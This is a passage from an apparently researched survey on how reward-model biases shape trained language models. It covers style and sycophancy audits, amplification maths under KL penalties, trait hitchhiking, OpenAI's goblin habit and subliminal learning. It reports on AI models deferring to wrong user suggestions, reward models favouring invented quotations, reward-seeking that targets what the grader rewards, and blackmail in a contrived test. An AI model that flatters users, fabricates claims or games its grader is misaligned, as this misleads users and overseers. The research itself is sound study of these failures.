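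Reward models can favour agreement with the user, which is a matter of substance rather than style. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, with the Skywork model built from Qwen3 8B at the low end and DeBERTa at the high end.

### Rewards for resembling a particular model

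A hedge or a bold marker is easy to isolate, but a model's overall manner of writing is not. To test whether reward models favour the manner of particular language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of ten tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a model m, a prompt x and a response y, they calculated

s_m(y | x) = log p_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

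Dividing by bytes keeps long responses from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens, and it makes models with different tokenisers comparable. But a high value could just mean that the text is ordinary and easy for any model to predict. The researchers therefore subtracted the median for the other nine models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_k(y | x) over the other models k

If model m gives a 400-byte response a log-probability of −200, s_m is −200/400 = −0.50. If the median for the other models is −0.65, Δs_m is 0.15, so the response is more typical of m than of the others. Δs_m is close to a log-ratio of two models, with the other models' median as the reference. The audit in effect checks whether an explicit reward model behaves partly like an implicit one.

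Each of 2,400 prompts had a chosen and a rejected response, and the responses came from 24 language models. Fein and colleagues calculated the Spearman rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward. For each reward model, the average absolute value of the ten correlations was between 0.08 and 0.12.

A correlation of 0.1 is very weak. Squaring it gives a rough estimate that about 1% of the variation in reward ranks is associated with resemblance to the model. If reward and resemblance were both normally distributed, the response that resembles the model more would have the higher reward in about 53% of random pairs.

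Some individual correlations were stronger. The highest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and resemblance to Qwen2.5 7B. This correlation corresponds to about 14% of the variation and a 63% chance. The lowest was −0.23, between DeBERTa's rewards and resemblance to Gemma 2 9B.

Answer quality could explain some of these correlations. All five reward models tended to give higher rewards to answers that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's, which would happen if that model's typical answers were good. Quality is a less likely explanation when the correlation is positive for one reward model and negative for another. Resemblance to Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.16 with DeBERTa's rewards and −0.21 with those of the Llama-based Skywork model, although DeBERTa also measures quality much less accurately.

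The reward models also do not simply favour the language model they were built from. Scores from the Skywork model built from Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with resemblance to Qwen3 8B and 0.17 with resemblance to Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from the one built from Qwen3 0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with resemblance to Qwen3 0.6B.

The subtraction also removes any habit that all ten models share. If every tuned model opens with "Certainly!", Δs_m will not show it, even if a reward model strongly favours the word. The method requires token probabilities, so Fein and colleagues could not test resemblance to models from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose responses are common in preference data.

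### Searching for unknown biases

Wang and colleagues looked for biases without starting from a list. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward on average but makes a response lose when a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two versions. For each of 20 topics, such as debugging code or conspiracy theories, the search runs as follows:

1. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
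2. A language model reads answers to the same prompt in order of reward and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share.
3. Another model rewrites answers to add each feature. The reward model and the judge compare the versions with and without it.
4. The features that combine the highest reward with the lowest approval from the judge survive, and a language model proposes variations on them.
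5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat several times. Three different models then rewrite new answers, and a feature must pass the test on these as well.

The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model in Fein and colleagues' audit. The search found 17 candidates across 7 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts.

#### Triple spaces and invented statements

The strangest finding was that the reward model preferred three spaces between words on questions about politics. The search found this by accident, after a typing error in one of the original answers led to the idea of testing spelling mistakes. The reward model penalised spelling mistakes, and it penalised repeated words even more. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the reward by 0.91, although the judge favoured it in only 22% of pairs. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41, and the judge favoured it in only 3%.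 The effect appeared on most, but not all, conversational topics.

Extra spaces pass the substitution test more clearly than bold type does, because they change no claim and do not help the reader. But language models rarely produce them, so a policy might never receive the reward during training.

For questions about events that never happened, the reward model also gave higher rewards to answers containing an invented quotation from an official or organisation. In one example, the words "as FromSoftware stated 'No crossplay changes.'" were added to an answer that said it couldn't verify a change to a video game. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details more generally. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, a difference that gives a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model. The judge favoured the answers with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs.

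The reward model scored versions with a specific but false statement higher than the original answers, which included an admission that something could not be confirmed. This preference fits the results on hedging, but it is a bias towards false content rather than an incidental feature.

#### What the search can find

To check for missed biases, Wang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the reward of any response with an affirmative opener, a markdown header or a list, plus random noise. The step that proposes features often identified the planted one even when the noise was large compared with the bonus. It worked best when the feature appeared in some but not most of the sampled responses. Rare features are therefore easy to miss at first, and the main chance of finding them is in the later variations.

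The researchers tested each condition only ten times, so the detection rates are imprecise. The check also covered only this one step, and the planted features were simple enough for a program to detect.

He and colleagues tested how far to trust plausible explanations of why a reward model scores one response above another. They added the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its reward. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations, between 35% and 38% passed both parts of the test, depending on the reward model. They also trained smaller models on the results of such tests, and the best of these reached 48%. Some failures may come from poor rewriting of the responses.

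### Refusal wording

Few audits cover refusals, and most of those compare different kinds of refusal rather than different wordings of the same one. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five responses to sensitive requests: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without usable details) and full compliance. They showed these responses to 480 people, each playing a user with a harmless or a harmful motive, and had five reward models and a GPT-4o judge score the same kinds of response.

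Among the four ways of not fully complying, people liked partial compliance best and the bare refusal least. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked the bare refusal first when the prompt stated a harmful motive. The models' rankings also differed, and two models ranked full compliance first on openly harmful requests, whatever the motive.

People's ratings are a poor guide to whether a model should refuse, since the participants liked full compliance best even when playing a user with a harmful motive. The ratings are more useful for comparing ways of refusing. But the refusals differ in substance, since one gives reasons and another gives information, so Zheng and colleagues' results do not show whether a reward model would score "As an AI language model, I cannot help with that" differently from "I won't help with that".

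The safety questions in RM-Bench have a similar limit. They test whether a reward model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so a reward model could choose correctly by recognising which model wrote the response or by spotting an apology. For the harmless requests, GPT-4o wrote both responses, but any stock refusal phrase still identifies the wrong one.

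A direct test would keep the decision fixed and vary only the words, for example by giving one refusal ten different openings. Wang and colleagues came closest to this when they tested one of their 17 candidates, the opening "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", on requests for political opinions. Only some of the answers were refusals.

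## How far does a biased reward change the model trained on it?

Audits measure how much a feature adds to a response's reward. The effect on the trained policy can be much larger or smaller than you would expect from that number, because it also depends on the KL penalty and on how often the policy showed the feature before training.

### A weak preference at the optimum

If a reward model adds 0.5 to every response that ends with a reminder, a response with the reminder beats an otherwise equal one only 62% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Wang and colleagues found a bonus of about this size in their audit, where the triple spaces added 0.41.

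Write the reward as r = q + b·s, where s is 1 if the response has the habit and 0 if it doesn't, b is the bonus, and q is the reward for everything else. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For a single prompt, adding up the responses with and without the habit gives

odds after training = odds before training × e^(b/β) × A

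The odds are the share of responses with the habit divided by the share without it. A is the average of e^(q/β) over the reference model's responses with the habit, divided by the same average over its responses without it. If the habit is unrelated to the rest of the reward, A is 1.

With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the middle factor is e⁵, or about 148. A habit found in 2% of responses has odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. Multiplying by 148 gives odds of 3.03, so about 75% of responses have the habit. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points and values of β.

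| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 2% | 3% | 20% | 75% |
| 20% | 29% | 75% | 97% |
| 50% | 62% | 92% | 99% |

The share stops at 75% because of the KL penalty. Going from 2% to 75% raises the average reward by 0.37 and the penalty by 0.24, a net gain of 0.13. Going from 2% to 100% would raise them by 0.49 and 0.39, a net gain of only 0.10. Without a KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, nothing in the objective stops the habit from reaching 100%.

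The calculation assumes that the bonus is the same for every response, but in real reward models it varies. For example, a policy trained on the reward model that Wang and colleagues audited might learn to use lists mainly in how-to guides.

It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs usually stop well before that, partly because a policy learns only from responses it writes. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If 2% of responses show a habit, 85% of groups of eight contain no example of it and so provide no direct evidence that the habit earns a bonus.

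Rare habits also grow slowly when they do appear. In the simplest case, where a policy has one adjustable number that sets the log-odds of the habit, the average push on that number is b · p(1 − p), where p is the habit's current share. The push is about 13 times as strong at 50% as at 2%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" behaviour and uses it to argue that the starting checkpoint for reinforcement learning matters a great deal. Two runs with the same reward and number of steps can end with very different shares of the habit if one began at 2% and the other at 20%.

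### What a preference dataset teaches

The calculation follows one habit, but a preference dataset can reward many at once. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, built a training method that shows which ones a model picks up:

1. Take a tuned model, Gemma 2 2B or 9B, and freeze its weights. At one layer, a sparse autoencoder splits the internal state into labelled features.
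2. Add a small trainable network, called an adapter. It reads the same state and chooses which features to turn up or down, and by how much.
3. Add these changes to the internal state and let the rest of the model run as usual.
4. Train only the adapter, using preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

The training loss was SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, with lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻|, the loss is

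−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The loss is low when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by a margin set by γ. Here β only scales the scores, since there is no KL penalty.

The researchers then used an automated process to sort the features by their labels into "alignment" features, which concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features, which concerned markdown, lists and punctuation. To test how much each group mattered, they stopped the adapter from changing that group and measured the loss again. With the full adapter, the loss was 2.58 for the 2B model and 2.46 for the 9B model. Without the adapter, it was 6.99 and 6.09.

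| Model | Features | Share of active features before | Relative change with adapter | Loss with this group left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Alignment | 22.8% | −44% | 2.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Style | 19.4% | +155% | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alignment | 19.2% | −54% | 2.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Style | 11.7% | +256% | 3.21 |

In the 2B model, style features rose from about a fifth of the active features to half. Stopping the adapter from changing these features removed 58% of its improvement in the loss, while doing the same for the alignment features removed about 1%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use presentation as a proxy for quality. The dataset's labels may have encouraged this, because they came from ArmoRM, which strongly favoured bold type in Zhang and colleagues' audit.

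The 9B result is weaker. Style accounted for 21% of the improvement and alignment for 6%. Even with both groups left alone, the loss was 4.10, so more than half of the improvement came from features that the researchers put in neither group.

Ferrao and colleagues emphasise the increase in loss divided by the number of features in the group. By that measure, a style feature mattered 37 times as much as an alignment feature in the 2B model and 5.5 times as much in the 9B model. But the 2B groups contained 15,391 style features and 11,143 alignment features, and the adapter changed only about 95 features at a time. The average therefore includes thousands of features that the adapter may rarely have changed, and a few dozen could account for nearly all of the effect. The average also treats features as independent. In the 9B model, the loss rose by 1.64 when the adapter left both groups unchanged,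 but the increases from leaving each group unchanged separately add up to only 0.96. Changing one group apparently makes up for part of the effect of not changing the other.

The sorting was also imperfect. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A fall in the activity of features labelled "honesty" also doesn't show that the model became less honest. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose slightly at both sizes.

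The damage to mathematics was much clearer. On GSM8K, the 2B model's score fell from 53.5% to 7.1% and the 9B model's from 75.7% to zero. Ordinary SimPO training of all the weights left the 2B model with a similarly low 4.4%, but the published 9B model trained that way scored 77.8%. The collapse at 9B therefore seems to come from the adapter, which works through only one layer, and not from the preference data alone. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features useful for satisfying preferences overlap with those needed for calculation. Switching off the style changes partly restored text quality, which suggests that the adapter had pushed style so far that its answers got worse.

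### How a habit spreads without a bonus

A reward model that gives a habit no bonus can still make it more common, because the factor A exceeds 1 when responses with the habit tend to score higher for other reasons.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are good and half are bad. The habit appears in 30% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 20% of all responses have it. A reward model that scores only quality trains the policy to write good responses. If the policy ends up writing only good responses and their mix stays the same, the habit's share rises to 30%. It then stops rising, because good responses earn the same reward with or without the habit. A bonus for the habit would keep pushing the share up.

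In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately linked response quality to mentions of "AI". They trained Qwen2.5 7B so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote both good responses that mentioned "AI" and poor responses that didn't. The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst responses to each prompt became a preference pair.

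When GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it chose the version without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the chosen response contained the keyword, while in just 0.12% only the rejected response did. People who labelled responses in the same way produced a similar imbalance (36.1% against 1.3%).

A reward model trained on these pairs turned the association into a bonus. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61. The researchers then used the reward in three ways:

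- *PPO*, a reinforcement learning method, raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.
- *DPO*, trained directly on the same pairs, also took the share to 100%.
- *Best-of-16 sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, raised it from 20% to 60%.

The formula helps to explain the jump. With a bonus of 0.61 and β = 0.1, a habit that starts at 19% would reach 99% at the optimum, even if it had no link to quality. With β = 1, it would reach only 31%. The habit's link to quality raises the share further in both cases.

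In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues replaced their own reward model with existing external ones that had not been trained on these pairs and did not favour the keyword. The share of selected responses containing "AI" still rose as the number of samples grew. This rise is the effect of A alone. The amplification disappeared when the researchers made responses with and without the keyword equally good, which is strong evidence that the keyword's link to quality caused the rise.

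An audit by paired rewrites would miss this kind of amplification. It holds the rest of the response fixed, so it would correctly show that the outside reward models gave the keyword no bonus. A developer also has to check how the habit correlates with reward across the policy's own responses.

The same procedure amplified nine other planted biases under best-of-N sampling, including promotion of Nike and statements that one sex is superior. Most of these biases concern substance, so the mechanism is not specific to style. The experiments also planted an unusually strong link between habit and quality, and they do not establish how strong such links are in ordinary models. Those links could have a systematic cause, since a model that learned both its best reasoning and its verbal habits from the same strong teacher may well show the two together.

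### Measuring what accompanies the reward

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) describe this process with an equation from evolutionary biology. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but it becomes more or less common because of what it accompanies.

Let s(x, y) be the amount of a trait in a response y to prompt x, and T its average over everything the policy writes. One training update multiplies the probability of each response by a weight

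ω(x, y) = π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)

If the way of scoring the trait stays fixed, the change in the average is exactly the covariance of the weight and the trait:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common when the responses that have it gain probability overall. In the earlier example, suppose one update multiplies the probability of every good response by 1.2 and every bad response by 0.8. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the habit's share rises from 20% to 22%.

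The full version, the Price equation, has a second term, E[ω · Δs], for cases in which a response's own score changes during the update. This can happen if researchers measure the trait inside the network. The second term is zero for surface features, because a bulleted list is still a bulleted list whichever checkpoint produced it.

The logarithm of ω is the log-ratio of two checkpoints, so researchers can estimate the covariance by sampling responses from the earlier checkpoint and scoring them with both. The equation holds for any update, whatever caused it, but it requires the probabilities from after the update. Researchers can therefore use it to attribute a change that has already happened, but to predict one, they must also assume how training will change the probabilities.

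Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. The reward depended only on quality, but a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor responses became rarer. A trait that no response had could not spread.

They then trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Estimates from the covariance closely matched the measured change.

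Unlike using bold type, following suggestions earned reward directly during training. A model that can't do the sum would be right 25% of the time by guessing, but 50% of the time by following a suggestion that is right half the time. The experiment shows that a reward for correctness can teach deference to the user, but a habit that doesn't improve correctness would probably spread less.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question with its own framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare them instead of relying on verbal arguments. The team, which is mainly concerned with misaligned traits, checked the framework in several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that,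 for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as figuring out what the grader rewards.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. By the same reasoning, a polite opener that accompanies good answers in every subject would be reinforced in all of them, while a habit tied to recipes would be reinforced only in recipes. But neither work tested openers, and a habit can also spread beyond its original setting, as mentions of goblins did in OpenAI's models.

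### Reward models and policies from the same base

The effect of a reward model also depends on which policy it trains. RewardBench 2 found that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model. A high score on a general test therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will suit a particular policy.

One possible reason is that a reward model judges text more accurately when it resembles what its base model would write. A preference for familiar style is a less convincing explanation, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models do not consistently favour the language model they were built from.

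Sharing a base between the policy and the reward model could also amplify their shared habits more strongly. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from the language models they start from. A policy from the same base may begin with the same leanings, so it would already show a shared habit often, and the reward model would give that habit a large bonus. Task results could improve even as such habits grow, so a developer would have to measure the two separately.

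### Does the style come from the reward at all?

Much of a tuned model's style may come from earlier stages of training. If its base model already wrote explanations as lists, or if supervised fine-tuning taught it to, then a biased reward is responsible for less of the tuned model's use of lists.

Mahapatra (2026) argues for a version of this view in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in the output of 13 models, then divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large collection of human text, so a ratio of 1 means equal use. Four of the models came in both base and tuned versions. The table gives the average ratio over the features. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect.

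| Model | Base version | Tuned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not cause the style. Mahapatra instead suggests that models write this way because users mostly ask for formal explanations, which contain more headers and lists than the average training document, and because writing one list item makes another likely.

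The base models support part of this argument. All of them overused some features, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest ratio for "delve into". But the data don't establish the conclusion about tuning. Three of the four averages rose, two of them more than doubled, and the OLMo average rose almost thirteenfold. Even that rise was not statistically significant, so the test is too weak to show that tuning has no effect.

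The averages are also hard to interpret because a single feature can dominate them. The tuned OLMo model's ratio for headers was about 2,097, which accounts for more than four fifths of its average. That ratio is so high largely because headers were rare in the human text used for OLMo. They were about 800 times as common in the text used for the other models, and the same output would have had a ratio of about 2.6 against that text.

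The study used 15 topics, all calling for explanatory prose in English. Human essays on the same topics would have been a fairer comparison than a general collection that includes fiction and web pages. The study also compared only base and final versions, so it could not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of training on a reward.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence that fine-tuning matters. It examines three traits in a version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers traced the date confusion and blackmail largely to the teacher model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses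 removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which properties of the text carry the traits. These traits are behaviours, not style, but they show that a model can acquire lasting habits before it is trained on any reward.

Reward training can nevertheless change language by itself. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) examined the strange wording that sometimes appears in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Koller proved that this training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, allows the language to drift without limit. In experiments, the drift appeared when models had to learn reasoning that their base model could not already produce.

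A program that checks the final answer doesn't score wording, so the wording can drift even without a reward for style. Koller also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. This may help explain why Olmo 3's reasoning model used more unusual constructions than its instruction-tuned model in Clark and colleagues' measurements, although those measurements also covered ordinary responses.

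#### A comparison that could decide it

Comparing Olmo 3's checkpoints from every training stage would show when a habit appears in that model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning for reward-seeking and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported. A finding about how reinforcement learning changes one model may therefore not hold for another.

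Comparing a surface habit across stages would need the same prompts at every stage. The base model would also need a few examples of the question-and-answer format, so that a difference in genre isn't mistaken for an effect of tuning.

Even then, a rise during reinforcement learning wouldn't show that the reward favoured the habit, because the habit could have accompanied better answers or drifted. To separate these causes, a researcher could train several copies of the same supervised checkpoint for the same number of steps:

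- one with the original reward;
- one with the habit's estimated bonus subtracted from the reward;
- one with rewards shuffled at random among the responses to each prompt.

If the habit grows equally in the first two copies, the bonus is not responsible. If the habit grows in the second but not in the third, it probably accompanies something else that the reward favours. Growth in all three would suggest drift or another side effect of the training method. Repeating the experiment from a supervised checkpoint with a different teacher would show how much the result depends on the starting point.

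The effects of supervised fine-tuning and the biased reward multiply, so it may not be possible to attribute a separate share of the result to each. With b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a habit that supervised fine-tuning has raised from 0.02% to 2% reaches 75% at the optimum. The same reward without the fine-tuning would raise it only to 3%, and fine-tuning alone would leave it at 2%.

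## How did a habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's models?

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. It traces the habit to a reward for one style of conversation. Developers seldom publish such investigations, so the case is a useful check on the mechanisms found in smaller experiments.

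Most of the mentions were metaphors. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 quoted ChatGPT's phrase "hiding exclusions like little goblins". Deleting "like little goblins" leaves the claim intact, so the goblins are incidental by the substitution test.

### From GPT-5.1 to the Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this, and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

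OpenAI did not find these levels alarming at the time. The blogger andreea points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI has not published absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean going from 1 response in 100,000 to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100.

Mentions of goblins increased more with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. pants2 found three in four messages of one chat. OpenAI then discovered that many of the mentions were in chats with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) describing a playful, enthusiastic mentor.

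Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 27 times the average rate per response. The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, about 0.34 times the average rate. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the prompt could also explain the concentration, since asking for playful language would bring out playful words even if no reward favoured them. OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the pattern, so the concentration alone doesn't establish what made the habit grow.

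### The audit of reward signals

OpenAI looked for the cause in responses that a model had written during reinforcement learning. Its coding agent, Codex, compared the rewards for responses to the same task that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for those that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

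The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of responses, and OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were. It also doesn't give the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21 to produce that percentage after rounding. If there were 21, then 16 favoured the creatures, and chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 1% of the time. The direction of the preference is therefore fairly secure, provided the datasets were independent.

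The audit also can't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the reward, because it did not use paired rewrites. Responses that mention goblins may be more playful throughout, and OpenAI designed this reward to favour playfulness. Deleting the goblins from the responses and scoring them again would show whether the word had an effect of its own.

Either explanation could make the word more common, and even a small advantage can greatly amplify a rare habit when the KL penalty is weak. If the word itself earned a bonus, correcting that bonus would be enough, but if the word accompanied playfulness, any reward for playfulness could bring it back. andreea notes that OpenAI does not disclose whether the reward came from a reward model, a judge or something else, so outsiders cannot test which explanation is right.

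### Generalisation during reinforcement learning

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit spread, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, both with and without that prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without it.

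A shared tendency would produce this pattern. The model uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely with the prompt can also make it more likely without it. If the update adds the same amount to the word's log-odds in both settings and the word remains rare, its frequency grows by nearly the same factor in both.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Its best evidence is that mentions rose together in both groups, although the reward applied to only one. This evidence isn't conclusive, since another reward could have favoured playful metaphors in both groups. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would test that, but OpenAI does not report one.

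Figures from actual use show a less even spread. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* takes them from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, to about 40 times the earlier rate, by 737% with Quirky and by 265% with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. These figures don't contradict the measurements from training, because the two releases differed in more than one reward and people probably ask each personality different questions. But they suggest that the habit spread mainly to styles similar to the one OpenAI had rewarded.

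### Model outputs as training data

Developers often reuse text from one model to train another, so a habit can outlast the reward that strengthened it. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes mentions of goblins more common in the responses a model writes during reinforcement learning, and some of those responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model that learns to imitate these examples becomes more likely to mention goblins. If its responses also become training data, the loop continues.

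OpenAI's evidence for this route is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses.

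GPT-5.5 was therefore trained on examples that mentioned goblins, and imitation is known to pass on verbal habits. How much imitation contributed here can only be inferred, because OpenAI gives neither the proportion of examples that contained the words nor, as andreea observes, the proportion that a model had written. GPT-5.5 also began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly.

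Engels and Nanda's work on Gemini suggests a way to separate these influences. OpenAI could have a model without the habit answer the same fine-tuning prompts, then retrain GPT-5.5 on the new responses with the same rewards. If the retrained model no longer had the habit, the old responses would have been necessary for it. If the habit came back during reinforcement learning, a reward would be the more likely cause.

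### Earlier goblins and outside tests

The habit predates GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a search of a personal chat history found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o conversation from November 2024 and "goblin" in March 2025. Both words are common on Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves "art goblins" or "chaos gremlins". Ace Linguist suggests that text from these sites may have entered the training data, but could not establish when.

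One person's chats cannot show how common the words were, and OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The two accounts are also compatible, since pretraining could have supplied the phrase "little goblin" and its association with casual, jokey writing, and the Nerdy reward could then have made the phrase more frequent.

Before OpenAI published its explanation, LMArena reported seeing the rise in goblin mentions in its own traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes that report and describes an attempt to reproduce the habit with direct questions. Without a system prompt, the author asked five GPT models, ten times each, to name a creature that starts with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and only GPT-5.2 answered "goblin", in five of its ten replies. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins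 in only 2 of 50 responses.

These negative results are weak evidence about the habit's cause, though the author took them as evidence against an origin in reward training. The habit consisted of using creatures as metaphors for other things, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. Ace Linguist also associates the creatures with casual conversation and never encountered them when addressing Codex in an authoritative tone.

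andreea raises a different objection, which is that OpenAI may have explained only the most visible part of the problem. The investigation began with complaints about overfamiliarity, and OpenAI doesn't report whether compliments or a mentor-like tone increased along with the goblins. *The goblins are the paperclips* similarly argues that people noticed this habit because it came down to a single noun that anyone could search for. A gradual change in formatting or in expressed confidence would be harder to spot.

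### Subliminal learning

Reused text can also carry traits that a search would not find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's text even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the main experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
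2. Researchers discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the prompt about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals with the open model Qwen2.5 7B.

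The numbers can carry the preference because the teacher's prompt slightly changes which digits it writes. Schrodi and colleagues later traced the signal to the tokens that teacher and student would predict differently. Excluding those tokens from training removed the effect. A student with the same starting weights can apparently reproduce the teacher's digits through an internal change that also makes it favour cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this change as the student copying the teacher's steering vector, a consistent shift in the model's internal state.

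#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. The open-model experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes the model's weights W₀ and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks, for example 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

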